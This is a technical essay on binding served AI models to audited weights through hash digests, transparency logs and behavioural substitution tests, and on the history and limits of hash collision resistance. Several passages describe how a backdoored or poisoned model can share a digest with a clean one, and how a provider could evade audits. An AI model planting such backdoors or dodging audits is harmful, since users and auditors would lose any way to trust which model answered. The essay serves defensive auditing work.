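root' = H(01 ‖ k ‖ l)
```

and compare it with the new signed root. If the operator had altered one of the first four entries, the two would not match, unless the operator had found a collision in H. A log with a million entries needs at most 21 hashes for such a proof. The log can't stop a provider from registering ten digests under one name, but customers, auditors and competitors can all see them there.

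The operator could still show auditors one version of the log and users another, so Laurie and colleagues treat every log as a trusted third party. Newer logs add *witnesses*, independent parties that remember the last root they signed and sign a new one only after checking that it extends the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets a client require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before trusting a root. If a client requires signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting roots of the same size would need 20 signatures in total. At least five witnesses would then have to sign both roots, which an honest witness never does.

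Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians. A single team operates the network, so the witnesses are less independent than 15 separately run devices would be. They also don't examine the log entries, so somebody else has to check that the logged audit results are genuine.

Without witnesses, users can still catch a dishonest operator by comparing roots. The IETF's draft *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), which covers logs of messaging keys, says that hiding entries from some users creates a "forked view". The fork is permanent because no consistency proof can rejoin the two versions once they differ. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says that clients of newer logs check the inclusion proof itself, whereas certificate clients accept the log's signed timestamp instead.

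A log can't reveal a collision, however. Two models with the same digest look like one model in the log.

### Tests of behaviour that need no digest

A user could ask the served model some questions and see whether it behaves like the audited one, so this machinery may seem unnecessary.

Cai and colleagues tried several versions of this in April 2025 and found it especially hard to detect a lower-precision copy of the right model. Classifiers trained to tell the copy's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing, though earlier work had separated unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores also barely differed, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Another test compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a reference copy. It did better on larger models, but when a fifth of the answers came from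 the 8-bit copy, it detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

Log-probabilities, which record how likely each word was under the model, gave the best signal. They can reveal even a change in numerical precision, but the tester needs the original weights for comparison. Of the eleven providers surveyed, none offered complete log-probabilities and four offered none. Cai and colleagues concluded that users had no robust software method against a provider determined to cheat.

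The tests have improved a great deal since then. *API-TAIL* scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still look odd. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, 200 requests were enough to catch it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The test failed every time in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. It caught that release 69% of the time when another company served it, so the result can depend heavily on how the provider runs the substitute. *API-TAIL* also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

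*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditing resellers that avoids this problem by using the official service as its reference. The auditor asks the reseller's service to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the choices with 5,000 stored responses from the official service. Among 16 models, the average evidence separated all 240 possible substitutions from honest service. For the four models with detailed cost figures, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

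However, the same test often rejected the right model when only its settings had changed. With GPT-6-Sol, it did so every time under the larger changes, such as a long added context or an assigned persona. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests can also wrongly flag honest providers because of their system prompts. Its test instead compares which software tools a model selects, and it rejected all 630 substitutions tried.

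A failed test shows that two services behave differently but not why, and a passed test shows only that the sample revealed no clear difference. Miao and colleagues say explicitly that they assess behaviour and don't verify weights. Their verdict also depends on the reference. If the official service quietly changed its model and a reseller passed the new one on, the reseller would look honest against the new official answers.

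An audit result carries over to a served answer only if the reference model is the one that was audited. If the model is open, the tester can download a copy, but would normally check it against a digest to make sure it is the right one. If the model is closed, only the provider, who is the party under suspicion, can supply the reference.

The verdict also applies to a batch of answers from a particular period. Zhang and colleagues point out that a service that passes may change models afterwards. If a provider uses a substitute model for one request in a thousand, chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that 200 test requests will include no substitutions. Even when an audit correctly detects substitution, users can't tell from the result which answers came from the wrong model.

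A cooperating provider can offer somewhat better evidence. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a secret statistical watermark in the short reasoning summary that a model shows with its answer. An auditor with the key can test whether the summary fits the claimed model. But the answer may come from somewhere else, and the researchers acknowledge that evidence about the answer requires a further link between it and the summary, such as attestation.

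Behavioural tests have a clear advantage in that they can detect changes outside the weights. A provider may run the right model, so the weights' digest is correct, but let it reason less than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) studies this problem.

### Audits that don't need a binding digest

Not every audit of a served model depends on a binding digest. An auditor could record a few thousand answers during the audit and compare the live service with them every week. That would probably work well against a reseller trying to save money on a large share of its traffic. An auditor who reports only how a service behaved during one week doesn't need a digest either, because the auditor makes no claim about later answers. An auditor who keeps a full copy of the weights and can inspect the provider's machines can compare the files directly, so a digest only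 saves time.

An audit depends on a binding commitment when the provider might cheat and people apply the audit's result to later answers because two digests match. The system of Schnabl and colleagues applies results this way, as do the private audits Luck and colleagues study. In both, the evidence that reaches the user identifies the model only by its commitment, so no amount of that evidence can make up for a commitment that isn't binding.

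Behavioural tests are also a poor substitute when the audit is about rare faults. A provider could train a copy of the audited model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The copy would answer almost everything else as the original does, and ordinary test questions would be very unlikely to include the phrase. The auditor could also miss such a fault in the original because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes, no generally effective method exists for finding a hidden backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But if the provider adds the fault after the audit, the weights change, and a binding digest exposes the swap even if nobody guesses the phrase.

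## Collision resistance and second-preimage resistance: who chooses the model

How well a digest protects users depends on who chose the model and when. If a provider tampers with its model after an audit, it has to make the altered file match a digest that is already public, which takes about 2^128 hashes for a 128-bit digest. If it prepares both models before publishing anything, it only needs to find two files with the same digest, which takes about 2^64 hashes.

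### Three properties of a hash function

*Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) defines the usual security properties as games. In each game, the adversary A learns the random key K of a hash function H_K. The games differ in what else A gets and what it must find.

```
preimage:          pick K and M at random; give A the values K and H_K(M)
                   A wins with any M′ such that H_K(M′) = H_K(M)

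second preimage:   pick K and M at random; give A the values K and M
                   A wins with M′ ≠ M such that H_K(M′) = H_K(M)

collision:         pick K at random; give A only K
                   A wins with M ≠ M′ such that H_K(M) = H_K(M′)
```

A hash function is *preimage resistant*, *second-preimage resistant* or *collision resistant* if no feasible adversary has more than a tiny chance of winning the game of that name. In the preimage game, the adversary is given a digest, but not the file that produced it, and must find a file with that digest. In the second-preimage game, the adversary is given a file and must find a different file with the same digest. Of the three, only the collision game lets the adversary choose both files, as the binding game for models does.

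Preimage resistance matters little for model substitution, because a dishonest provider normally already has a file that matches the digest. Preimage resistance would stop a host that had never obtained the audited weights from constructing a matching file.

Collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance. Anyone with a program that finds a second file with the same digest as a given file can pick a file, run the program and obtain a collision. The reverse is false. If a good hash function is changed so that a file of all zeros and a file of all ones both get the digest 0, anybody can name a collision, but a random file is almost never one of those two, so finding a second file that matches it is about as hard as before. Rogaway and Shrimpton use this example among others.

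The standard definition of second-preimage resistance assumes a randomly chosen file, but trained weights are not random. A hash function could meet the definition and still give no protection to a developer who published one particular file, such as the all-zeros file. Rogaway and Shrimpton therefore define a stricter version that covers every fixed file and leaves only the key random. Another version fixes the function and leaves the file random, which suits functions without a key. Neither quite describes a particular model hashed with SHA-256, because both the file and the function are fixed. The practical claim is therefore that nobody knows a method for finding a second file with the same hash.

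### An honest developer and an outside host

Suppose an honest developer trains a model and publishes the weights and their digest. Another company hosts the model and wants to serve an altered copy under the same digest. The host did not choose the original file, so it has to find a second preimage. Second-preimage resistance is enough to stop it, even if other people can produce collisions between files they choose themselves.

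*Computer Security*, a university course by Jacobs and Daemen (2017), explains the difference with a contract. Alice agrees to buy Bob's house for €300,000 and writes the contract, and both sign a printout of its digest. If Bob later wants to claim €500,000, he needs a different contract with the same digest as Alice's, which is a second preimage. Alice can cheat more easily because she needs only a collision. Before sending Bob anything, she can prepare two contracts that share a digest, one for €300,000 and one for €100,000.

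The size of a model makes the host's task slightly easier, because SHA-256 processes a file in 512-bit pieces and a long file gives an attacker more intermediate values to target. NIST's *Hash Functions* web page gives SHA-256's second-preimage strength as 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces. A 140 GB model has about 2^31 pieces, so its second-preimage strength is about 225 bits, and an attack would take about 2^225 hashes.

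A Merkle tree also makes a second preimage easier to find. A forged block is useful to the host if its hash matches that of any of the 34 million real blocks, so the work falls from 2^256 to about 2^231 hashes. Hashing each block together with its position would prevent this, because a forged block would then have to match one particular hash. With a 256-bit hash, the reduction makes no practical difference.

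### A provider that makes both models

A provider that engages in fairwashing, as Anchuri and colleagues describe it, can choose both the unbiased model and the biased one before it publishes a digest. The verifier therefore needs collision resistance. Second-preimage resistance doesn't help, because it protects only a file that the adversary didn't choose, and here the provider chooses both.

The auditor can't fix this by computing the digest itself, because two models that collide have the same digest.

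Signatures have the same problem when one person writes a document and another signs it. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, describes a "malicious message preparer" who finds two messages with the same digest, gets a signature on one, and then accuses the signer of signing the other. Dang therefore rates a hash function's security for signatures by its collision resistance, which is weaker than its second-preimage resistance. In an audit, the provider likewise prepares the model and the auditor signs its digest.

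### A third party that supplies part of the release

A model release usually contains more than one file, and the developer may not have made all of them. A contractor might supply an adapter (a small set of extra weights), or another project might supply the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. In this scenario, the developer is honest and computes the digest of the whole release.

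The developer needs collision resistance against its own supplier, even though the supplier doesn't publish the digest. The supplier chose its part before the digest existed, so it could have prepared two versions that give the release the same digest. The developer checks and includes the harmless one, and later the supplier, or a host working with it, swaps in the other. This is much closer to the case of a provider that makes both models than to the case of an outside host.

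The supplier's task also depends on how the developer computes the digest. If the developer hashes everything as one long string, the supplier generally has to predict what will come before its part. If the developer hashes each file separately and then hashes the list of digests, the supplier can use any two files that collide. But if the developer trains the supplied weights further before release, the supplier can't predict the final weights and, like an outside host, needs a second preimage.

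### Target collision resistance

Naor and Yung introduced a property between these two in 1989, and Bellare and Rogaway, in *Collision-Resistant Hashing* (1997), gave it the name *target collision resistance*. Its game has two stages:

```
target collision:  A picks M
                   pick K at random; give K to A
                   A wins with M′ ≠ M such that H_K(M′) = H_K(M)
```

The adversary chooses the first file, as a dishonest provider would, but has to do so before it learns the key that selects the hash function. Preparing a colliding pair in advance doesn't help, because the pair will almost certainly not collide under that key. Once the adversary learns the key, it has to find a different file with the same hash as the one it already chose.

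In an audit, the provider would hand over the weights first. The auditor would then draw a random key, hash the weights with it, and sign the key together with the digest. If the auditor signed only the digest, the provider could look for a second model and a second key that together produce the same digest. Halevi and Krawczyk, in *Strengthening Digital Signatures via Randomized Hashing* (2006), define *enhanced* target collision resistance, which holds even when the adversary can change the key in this way.

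The method fails if the provider draws the key, since it can then try keys and models together before publishing anything. Dang likewise warns that random values don't protect anyone from a misbehaving signer. The random string in a commitment of the form H(m ‖ ρ) doesn't help either, because the provider picks ρ.

Halevi and Krawczyk accept that a signer might find collisions, because a signer is liable for every message that carries their valid signature. This rule is reasonable for contracts but doesn't help much with models. A user wants to know that the auditor tested the model that answered, and making the provider liable for two models doesn't establish that.

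Keyed digests also have practical drawbacks. Two auditors of the same model would publish different digests, so outsiders couldn't tell that they had tested the same weights, and a server would have to hash the whole model again for each auditor's key. The usual ways of hashing long files would also have to change. Bellare and Rogaway show that the Merkle–Damgård design can lose target collision resistance even if the small function inside it has the property. Their basic tree scheme preserves it but uses a separate key at each level, or about 26 keys for 34 million blocks. For an auditor who already uses SHA-256, the benefit would mainly be protection in case somebody later finds a fast way to produce collisions.

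### What each search costs

With an ideal n-bit hash function, each new file has a chance of 1 in 2^n of matching a given digest, so finding a second preimage takes about 2^n hashes. A collision takes only about 2^(n/2), a limit known as the *birthday bound*. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above one half, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Hashes also form pairs. After q hashes there are about q²/2 of them, and each pair matches with a chance of 1 in 2^n, so

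```
expected number of matches   ≈   q² / 2^(n+1)
```

At q = 2^(n/2), this is one half. According to Stevens's *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*, the search takes about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) hashes on average. Memory isn't much of an obstacle. Storing 2^64 digests of 16 bytes each would take about 295 million terabytes, but Stevens notes that a known search method needs very little storage and is easy to divide among many machines.

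The table gives the time for 2^(n/2) and 2^n hashes at 10^12 hashes per second. It leaves out the factor of 1.25 and the small reduction for long files.

| Digest length | Collision | Second preimage |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0.004 seconds | 213 days |
| 96 bits | 4.7 minutes | 2.5 billion years |
| 128 bits | 213 days | 1.1 × 10^19 years |
| 256 bits | 1.1 × 10^19 years | 3.7 × 10^57 years |

A small company could compute 10^12 hashes per second. Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), estimate that one GTX 1060, a cheap gaming graphics card, would need 107 years to do the work of 2^63.5 hashes with SHA-1, an older function. This is nearly 4 billion hashes per second, so about 260 cards would reach that speed. At the $35 monthly rent per card that they quote, 2^64 hashes would cost around $64,000. The provider also doesn't have to hash 140 GB on every attempt, because it can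 reuse the work for any unchanged part of the file.

A 128-bit digest protects an honest developer's model very well against an outside host, but it gives poor protection against a provider that chooses both models. A 256-bit digest is long enough for both cases.

People sometimes shorten a digest to save space on a page or in a database. Dang's rule is that a shortened digest must have at least twice as many bits as the collision strength it needs, so an auditor who wants 112 bits of strength needs a digest of at least 224 bits. Cutting a SHA-256 digest to 96 bits leaves only 48 bits of collision strength, however good SHA-256 is. If a model card shows only the first 16 hexadecimal characters, which is 64 bits of the digest, a provider could find two models that share those characters in a few milliseconds. Short forms are fine as labels, but anyone checking a model should compare the whole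 digest. NIST has decided to withdraw Dang's document, but its current web page still gives collision strength as half the digest length, which is 128 bits for SHA-256.

### Whether both files can be working models

A collision is useful to a provider only if one file is a model that passes the audit and the other is a model worth serving. One might expect this requirement to make the search much harder.

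Needing a match between two different models hardly slows the provider's search, because the provider decides which files to hash and can make more than enough near-identical copies of each model by changing its weights slightly. If half of the files in the search are copies of the model for the auditor and half are copies of the model for users, about half of all matches will be between the two groups. This raises the average work by a factor of only √2, from 268 days to 378 for a 128-bit digest at the speed above.

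The objection is more serious when the provider uses a flaw in the hash function to find collisions faster. The simplest such attacks produce *identical-prefix* collisions, in which the two files are the same except for a short, random-looking stretch in the middle. The attacker has little control over the contents of that stretch, so it is hard to create a useful difference between two models this way.

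In a *chosen-prefix* collision, the adversary starts with any two beginnings, P and P′, and finds endings C and C′ such that

```
H(P ‖ C) = H(P′ ‖ C′)
```

Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) introduced the term "chosen-prefix collision". The adversary can choose beginnings of any length and content, so P could contain one model and P′ another. Only the endings look random, and they have to sit in the files without doing damage. Stevens lists hiding such material as one of the two main obstacles to using collisions in practice. Deng, Zhang and Shao (2023) overcame this obstacle for models in *Seeing Is Not Always Believing*, where they made a clean model and a poisoned one with the same digest under MD5, an old and broken hash function.

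Chosen-prefix attacks that exploit a flaw in a hash function are harder to develop than identical-prefix ones, so there may be a period when a function has known collisions but nobody can make two useful models collide. Relying on that period would be unwise, since for MD5 it lasted about three years.

### Whether a provider would plan ahead

The other obstacle Stevens lists is timing. The adversary has to create both files together, before either digest is public, because a collision attack can't target a digest that already exists. He writes that nobody has an effective attack on an existing digest, even for MD5.

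This does rule out some frauds. Suppose a provider commits honestly in March, then wants to switch to a much cheaper model that a competitor releases in June. The provider could not have prepared a collision with the new model in March, so it would need a second preimage.

But many substitutions don't depend on later events. A provider can make a lower-precision copy or a biased variant as soon as it has the original, and it usually decides when to publish the digest. It may also know about the audit months in advance. Halevi and Krawczyk point out that with a fixed hash function, an attacker can compute a collision offline and use it at any later time. A provider that didn't prepare a collision for one version of a model can prepare one for the next, since each version needs a new digest. An auditor can remove this advantage by drawing a key after receiving the weights. If the auditor only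 signs a SHA-256 digest, the audit relies on collision resistance.

If someone finds a practical way to produce SHA-256 collisions in 2035, a digest that a provider entered in a public log in 2026 will still bind the provider to one model, provided that second preimages remain infeasible and the provider had no secret way to produce collisions in 2026. Auditors would have to stop accepting new SHA-256 digests, but they wouldn't have to throw out the old audits.

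## Published cases of two files under one digest

MD5 and SHA-1, two hash functions that much of the internet relied on, are no longer collision resistant. MD5, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, has a 128-bit digest, so finding a collision should have taken about 2^64 hashes. In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented colliding messages at a conference in California. The next year, Wang and Hongbo Yu reported that finding a collision took between 15 minutes and an hour on a large IBM computer.

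These first collisions were between short, meaningless strings, and many organisations used that as an excuse to keep using MD5. The excuse no longer held after the chosen-prefix attack of 2007, which took about 2^50 evaluations of MD5's inner function. Its inventors used it to make two digital certificates that named different people but had the same digest.

### A forged certificate authority and the Flame malware

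A browser trusts a website's certificate because a certificate authority has signed the certificate's digest. In December 2008, Stevens and six other researchers announced that they had created a fake certificate authority. A commercial authority had signed an ordinary-looking website certificate for them, and they had made a second certificate with the same MD5 digest that allowed its holder to issue certificates. The signature was valid for both, so browsers would have accepted any certificate the fake authority issued, for any website.

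According to the researchers' paper, the computation took about 2^49 evaluations of the inner function, roughly a day's work for a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. The researchers gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it. The commercial authority stopped signing with MD5 within hours, more than four years after the first collision.

In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which let Flame pass as a Windows update. Stevens examined the forged certificate and found traces of a chosen-prefix attack that differed from every published one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a hash function was safe until somebody published a collision, because somebody else may have had one earlier.

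### SHA-1

NIST published SHA-1 in 1995. Its digest has 160 bits, so the birthday bound is 2^80 hashes. In 2005, Wang, Yin and Yu described an attack that would take about 2^69 hashes, still too many for anyone to carry out at the time. The first collision came in February 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, released two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Finding it took the equivalent of 2^63.1 evaluations of SHA-1's inner function, using about 6,500 years of CPU time and 100 years of GPU time.

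This was an identical-prefix collision, so the researchers had little freedom over how the files differed. It still caused accidental damage when a developer added both PDFs to the code repository of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, as part of a test. The repository software used SHA-1 to recognise duplicates, so it treated the two files as the same and stopped working properly.

Leurent and Peyrin produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in January 2020, using 900 rented gaming GPUs for two months at a cost of about $75,000. They used it to make two keys in different people's names for PGP, which signs and encrypts email. Anyone who signed the first key to vouch for its owner also unknowingly vouched for the second. GnuPG, a widely used free PGP program, responded by rejecting SHA-1 signatures of this kind made after January 2019.

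NIST has been slow to retire SHA-1. It disallowed the function for most new signatures after 2013, and in December 2022 it told users to phase it out completely by December 31, 2030, which is 25 years after the first published attack and nearly 14 years after the first collision. An auditor who relies on that deadline and accepts SHA-1 digests until 2030 would be accepting digests that a provider could defeat for at most tens of thousands of dollars.

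### A clean model and a poisoned one

Deng and colleagues showed that two working AI models can share an MD5 digest. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They also made a version with a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that a particular trigger in the input sets off. They then produced two files with the same digest, one from each model.

| | Clean file | Poisoned file |
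|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 438,006,125 | 438,006,125 |
| MD5 digest | same | same |
| Accuracy on normal reviews | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Score for the attacker's answer when the trigger is present | 0.051 | 1.000 |

Making the two files collide didn't change either model's accuracy or trigger scores. Neither an ordinary accuracy test nor a comparison of file sizes would tell them apart.

In a second experiment, the researchers made a clean and a poisoned copy of the training data CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The two copies had the same size and MD5 digest. Image classifiers trained on either copy were 91.7% accurate, but the one trained on the poisoned copy labelled a target picture as a cat. A digest of the training data can therefore fail in the same way as a digest of the weights.

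The attacker must publish the files, choose the victims and control their network connection well enough to redirect the download, while everyone else receives the clean file. This would be hard for most outsiders. A dishonest provider of a served model doesn't need to do any of it, because the provider already decides which file its servers load.

A larger model would have little extra protection against MD5 collisions than BERT, which is tiny by current standards. MD5 processes bytes the same way whatever they represent, and the part of a collision search that takes the most computation doesn't grow with file size.

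Deng and colleagues also trained a small neural network to spot the random-looking material that a collision leaves in a file. It worked almost perfectly when the training and test material came from the same kind of file. A detector trained on BERT was 100% accurate on ViT, an image model, but only 57% accurate on CIFAR-10. Detectors trained on photographs or reviews did no better than guessing on BERT or ViT. The experiments didn't include an attacker trying to evade the detector.

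For anyone who has the file, its SHA-256 digest is a better check, because it would differ between the two BERT files. The researchers recommend abandoning MD5 for checking AI models. In 2023, popular download pages for datasets, including CIFAR's, still offered MD5 checksums.

### Checksums for accidents

Some file checksums never had any collision resistance. CRC-32, a 32-bit checksum common in network equipment and zip files, was designed only to detect accidental damage in storage or transmission. A random change to a file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of leaving the checksum unchanged, but someone who wants to alter a file and keep its CRC-32 value can do so with almost no computation.

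Even a detector designed to catch a malicious attacker can fail to be binding. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) addresses an attacker who flips a few bits of a model's weights in memory while the model runs. Earlier research had shown that a handful of well-chosen flips can make a network less accurate than random guessing. HASHTAG computes an 8-bit hash of the most vulnerable layers before deployment, then recomputes it during use and raises an alarm if the hash has changed.

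In tests against the strongest known attack of this kind, HASHTAG detected every case with no false alarms. It needed less than 1.3 KB of storage and added less than 1% to the running time. The hash always detects a change to a single weight. A change to several weights in a layer has a 1 in 256 chance of going undetected. If two protected layers are changed this way, the chance that both changes go undetected is 1 in 65,536.

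These odds depend on the attacker being unable to compute the hash. The attacker may know which layers HASHTAG checks and which hash function it uses, but the model's owner keeps secret the order in which the weights enter the function. This is sensible when the owner is honest and the attacker is an outsider.

In an audit, the suspect is the owner, who would know the secret order and could test any number of altered models. An 8-bit hash has only 256 values, so with one protected layer the owner would expect to find two versions with the same hash after about 20 attempts. Giving the secret to the auditor instead wouldn't help users much, since they couldn't recompute the hash themselves, so a public commitment has to remain binding even when the owner knows exactly how to compute it.

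### SHA-256 and SHA-3 in late 2026

Nobody has published a collision for full SHA-256 or any full SHA-3 function. Researchers measure how close they are to finding one by attacking shortened versions. For SHA-256, which mixes each 64-byte piece of a file in 64 steps, they look for collisions in versions with fewer steps.

For more than a decade, the best collision attack on SHA-256 reached 31 steps. It was only theoretical until 2024, when *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reported a colliding pair found in 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. In February 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues described the first attack on 37 steps in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended practical collisions to 35 steps in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. In June 2026, Li, Liu and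 colleagues reported a 38-step attack with complexity 2^104.3 in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, and reduced the complexity for 36 steps to 2^58.1.

At the speed of 10^12 hashes per second used earlier, 2^58.1 hashes take about three and a half days and 2^104.3 take about 790 billion years. The two attacks are only two steps apart, and the full function has another 26 steps. The June attack doesn't extend to 39 steps of SHA-256, because the attacker can't control part of the computation and that part is too unlikely to produce the result the attack needs.

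*Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) lists the best results for SHA-3 as of August. SHA-3 has 24 rounds, each of which does much more than one step of SHA-256, so the number of rounds in one isn't directly comparable to the number of steps in the other.

| Function | Full length | Practical collisions | Furthest collision attack |
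|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 64 steps | 35 steps; 36 within reach | 38 steps, at 2^104.3 |
| SHA-512 | 80 steps | 35 steps | 39 steps, at 2^178 |
| SHA3-256 | 24 rounds | 5 rounds | 5 rounds |
| SHA3-384 | 24 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds, at 2^164.1 |

A publisher can still use SHA-256 for new commitments, though its security margin is smaller than it seemed in 2023. SHA-3 has a much larger margin. For digests that are already public, the relevant attacks are preimage and second-preimage attacks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, extended preimage attacks on SHA-256 from 45 steps to 47. Collision attacks have not reached as many steps, but a preimage attack counts as a success if it takes any less work than 2^256 hash computations, so even a record-setting one can be completely impractical to run.

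### Weaknesses found by AI

The 2026 attacks on SHA-256 used automated solvers, which search for patterns that meet a long list of conditions. AI models that work more like a human cryptanalyst have so far made only small gains against widely used hash functions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improving attacks on SHA-1 and Poseidon, a hash function designed for cryptographic proofs, by less than a factor of ten.

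Less-studied functions have fared much worse. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) collects 191 tasks, mostly from designs submitted to NIST competitions. In November 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax reported that an internal model had found practical collisions in two of them, Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, both unsuccessful SHA-3 candidates. On a single processor core, the Waterfall collisions took 0.045 seconds and the Blender ones between 0.36 and 2.3 seconds. Both designs had been public since the competition, but nobody had previously produced a collision for the full version of either.

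In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose and test attacks on published schemes, then checked the results themselves. The agents found a commitment scheme in which a published value could be opened to every possible message, and a signature scheme whose hash function gave two readable messages of equal length the same digest. Both attacks exploited mistakes in what the designers had built on top of a hard problem, and the problem itself remained hard. A well-studied hash function wouldn't protect a model commitment from a similar error in how the weights are encoded.

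On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and urged a faster move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This is indirect evidence that SHA-3 is unaffected, and much weaker evidence about SHA-256, since one of those standards, the signature scheme ML-DSA, uses a SHA-3 function to hash the messages it signs.

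### HAWK and the value of expert review

The case for SHA-256 rests on years of failed attacks, and a recent result about HAWK, a digital signature scheme, helps test how much this kind of evidence is worth. HAWK isn't a hash function, but its designers also relied on a problem that was only believed to be hard. That problem involves *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

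On May 14, 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the candidates that advanced after 18 months of evaluation. Ten weeks later, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key size. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with light guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work needed to recover the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38.

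The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts the security of HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, and perhaps as low as 81, against a target of 128. The designers withdrew it as a result. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the evaluation process worked, since the flaw was found before anyone deployed the scheme.

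That is a fair defence of the process, but a user who had relied on the first 18 months of review would have been wrong. There had been a clear warning in earlier research, which proved that an efficient way to find a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice would lead to an attack, but left open whether one existed. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on NIST's mailing list, John Preuß Mattsson quotes NIST as calling HAWK's security assumptions "relatively novel". Surviving a given period of review is weaker evidence of security when few people have worked on the problem and an obvious question about it is still open.

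SHA-256 has a much stronger record, having withstood more than twenty years of attacks by many groups. Aumasson, who helped design BLAKE3, also thinks that hash functions of this type are a poor target for AI. HAWK had a clean mathematical structure that a clever idea could exploit, whereas ordinary hash functions repeatedly mix incompatible operations so that no simpler description exists. Attackers are left mostly with *differential* methods, which track how small input changes spread through the steps, and people have already explored these thoroughly. Aumasson is confident that AI models won't find practical collisions in SHA-3 or BLAKE3.

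The history of MD5 and SHA-1 is the best reason to doubt SHA-256. Both were messy designs of the same general type, and differential methods broke both, MD5 after 13 years and SHA-1 after 22. The first warning for MD5 came in 1996, when Hans Dobbertin found a collision in a modified setting, eight years before anyone found one in MD5 itself. SHA-1 had 12 years of warning. For SHA-256, the warning sign is the number of steps that attacks can reach, which rose faster in 2026 than in the previous decade.

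It is also hard to know how much effort researchers have put into attacking an algorithm with a good reputation, because they seldom publish failed attacks. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve on the known attacks against AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, it first said that there was nothing to find. After some encouragement, it found a way to make the best attacks on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher has 10 rounds and remains unbroken. A target's reputation may discourage human researchers too.

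*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that a weakened assumption doesn't always mean a broken system. Late in 2026, an internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on the lattice problems behind two NIST standards. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with key length than that of earlier attacks, which matters a great deal to theorists. But *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (News Wire, 2026) reports an expert group's finding that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones. Against even the smallest versions of the two standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The security of a published digest likewise depends on how much computation it takes to find a collision at that digest's actual length.

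### What a publisher can do

A publisher doesn't have to bet everything on one hash function. It can publish two digests of the same file, made with functions of unrelated design, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256:

```
D(M) = SHA-256(M) ‖ SHA3-256(M)
```

Two models M and M′ then match only if they collide under both functions. If someone learns to produce SHA-256 collisions, each colliding pair will still almost certainly have different SHA3-256 digests. The combination is therefore at least as strong as the stronger function. But Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that joining two digests can add little strength when one comes from a function that processes its input piece by piece, as SHA-256 does.

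MD5 and SHA-1 would be a bad pair because both are broken and their designs are closely related, so an advance against one is likely to help against the other. SHA-256 and SHA-3 have different internal structures.

The second digest helps only if somebody checks it. A user who accepts a match on either digest is relying on the weaker function. An enclave that checks the weights it loads against only the SHA-256 digest gets no benefit from the second, even if the audit report lists both. The enclave would have to compute both digests, which for a large model means reading the whole file twice or running both functions in one pass.

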